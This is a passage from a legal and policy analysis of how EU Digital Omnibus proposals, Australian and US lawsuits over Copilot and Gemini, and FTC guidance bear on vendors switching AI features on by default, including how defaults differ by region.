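| Developing and operating AI | A new article allowing companies to rely on "legitimate interests" | Keep such an article, with changes |
| Reading a device | Move the rule to the GDPR where personal data is involved | Leave it in the ePrivacy Directive, with more exceptions |

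The Commission's definition could have taken some telemetry out of the GDPR's scope. Usage records labeled with a code instead of a name would not be personal data for a vendor that had no realistic means of identifying the employee. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) opposed the change, arguing that the current test is needed to cover modern ways of identifying people, such as linking several datasets. The member states also rejected it, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

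Both versions lean toward opt-out for AI. The existing legal basis of "legitimate interests" lets a company use personal data without consent if its interests outweigh the effects on the people concerned, who can object. The Commission's new article would confirm that developing and operating AI can qualify as a legitimate interest.

noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy group that Max Schrems founded after bringing the cases named for him, calls the Council's version a "digital expropriation". The group argues that using personal data "in the context of AI" would become lawful almost automatically. It adds that the Council's text refers only to the ordinary right to object, which applies in specific cases, whereas the Commission had proposed an unconditional one.

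Rudl describes the change more cautiously, as AI training on the existing but shaky basis of Article 6. An earlier draft from May, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), still required companies to weigh their interests against people's rights and meet all other GDPR requirements. It also excluded what people type into prompts from a planned exception for sensitive data. If the final law keeps those limits, noyb's "automatically" is too strong. But even a modest version would make it easier for vendors to defend using data by default unless people object.

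An employer's contract would still matter under either version. A vendor that holds email as a processor needs the customer's instructions to use it, and the vendor's own legitimate interest doesn't override a contractual ban on training. Personal accounts, where the vendor is the controller, pose the greater risk. If an employee pastes a client's letter into a personal chatbot, the right to object belongs to the client, who may never learn of it.

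Changes to the device rule could affect telemetry more. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's analysis, explains that the Commission would have split the rule, leaving personal data to the GDPR and the rest to the directive. The Council prefers to keep one rule and exempt more uses from consent. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) lists these uses as providing a service, measuring audiences and keeping a device secure. A software maker could argue that counting how many people use a command is audience measurement. Regulators might disagree, since the exemption seems to be meant for websites, but the vendor would have a better case than it has today.

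The package could also make it harder to find out what software records about employees. The Commission proposes to let companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. The Dutch assessors of Copilot used access requests to learn what Microsoft kept. netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* reported in November 2026 that a study by the European Trade Union Institute had concluded that the proposal weakens workers' data rights.

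### Cases in Australia and the United States

Outside Europe, the most direct challenges to default-on AI have come under consumer law and wiretapping law. Both cases below concern individual subscribers and users, so they are only indirectly relevant to employers.

**Australia.** The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft in the Federal Court in October 2025. Microsoft had added Copilot to its Personal and Family plans a year earlier and raised their prices. The annual Personal plan rose 45%, from A$109 to A$159, and the Family plan rose from A$139 to A$179. The regulator alleges that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers with automatic renewal that they could pay the new price or cancel. They had a third option, a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but Microsoft showed it only to people who had started to cancel.

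Microsoft apologized in November 2025 and offered refunds to subscribers who switched to a Classic plan, but this did not by itself end the court case. The regulator accuses Microsoft of misleading customers and does not argue that a company may never add AI to an existing product. Microsoft could probably have avoided the dispute by describing all three options in its first email. Administrators can have similar trouble finding the switch for an AI feature, but the case doesn't give businesses a right to one that is easy to find.

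**United States.** In *Thele v. Google*, a proposed class action filed in federal court in California in November 2025, the plaintiff alleges that Google turned on Gemini for Gmail, Chat and Meet in October without users' consent. The claim relies on the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 law against wiretapping and secretly recording confidential communications. When similar allegations were spreading online in November, Google told reporters that it had not changed anyone's settings and did not use Gmail content to train its Gemini model.

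The dispute depends partly on what happened to the settings and on whether a company intercepts email when its software analyzes messages it already stores for the user. Consent creates problems for both sides. The California law generally requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation, and a person who writes to a Gmail user hasn't seen that user's settings. But differences between users can prevent a class action. In an earlier case over Gmail's scanning of messages for advertising, a judge in the same district let the claims proceed in 2013 but refused to certify a class in 2014 because the court would have to examine each user's consent separately.

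In a February 2024 post, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it adopted looser data practices, such as using people's data to train AI, and disclosed this only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. The post created no new rule, so to enforce the warning the FTC has to bring a case under its general power against unfair and deceptive practices. The post cited cases the FTC had already brought, including one involving a genetic testing company that had changed its privacy policy retroactively.

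GitHub's 2026 training program would be hard to challenge under this standard because GitHub announced it a month ahead and it applies to interactions after the start date. Atlassian's data contribution policy is closer to what worried the FTC, since it permits a new use of data that customers had already stored. But Atlassian also announced the change and gave administrators months to respond. The FTC warned against concealment, so a vendor can comply and still turn on every setting by default.

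### Does the law explain the defaults?

Vendors often ship the same feature with different defaults in different regions, which suggests that they take the law into account. The regions that share a default help to show which law. A vendor worried only about the GDPR would probably treat the UK and Switzerland much like the EU, because their data protection laws are similar, while a vendor worried about EU competition rules would probably make an exception only for the EU or the EEA.

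| Default | Where it differs | What the borders suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Google's smart features | Off in the EEA, Japan, Switzerland and the UK | Privacy law, since EU competition rules don't reach three of those places |
| Automatic Copilot app | Not installed in the EEA | Competition rules, since Swiss and UK customers still get the app |
| Claude throughout Copilot, January 2026 | Off in the EU, EFTA and the UK | Data protection, including promises about location |
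| Claude in Excel and PowerPoint, May 2026 | On in those same regions for many tenants | Data protection law did not keep it off |
| Flex routing, April 2026 | Offered only in the EU and EFTA, and on for many tenants | Data protection law did not keep it off |

Google's settings are the best evidence that law affects defaults. They are off by default in four places with strong privacy rules, including Japan, which protects the secrecy of communications. Google also warns that sharing data with its other services in the EU may involve further controls under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, so more than one law may have influenced the same settings.

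The evidence for a competition-law motive is clearer with the Copilot app. Microsoft had already faced an EU investigation for bundling Teams with its office programs, and the Digital Markets Act applies to Windows. A data protection motive would not explain why laptops in Switzerland get the app and those in Austria don't. These are inferences from geography, since neither company has published its legal reasoning.

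The 2026 settings show how little effect the GDPR has on defaults. When Microsoft turned on Claude in Excel and PowerPoint in Europe, it encouraged administrators to check their settings. Because Anthropic was already a subprocessor under Microsoft's contract, Microsoft could argue that it had met its duties under Article 28. That left customers to decide whether the processing was necessary under Article 25. A vendor that reads the GDPR this way can turn a feature on by default in Europe without expecting to be the one fined.

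Microsoft kept Claude off by default in the UK in January but plans to turn it on by default on December 9, with the processing still in the United States. No change in UK law explains the reversal. Microsoft apparently became more willing to accept the legal risk, or more interested in having customers use Claude. UK employers have the same duty to justify the processing as when the feature was off.
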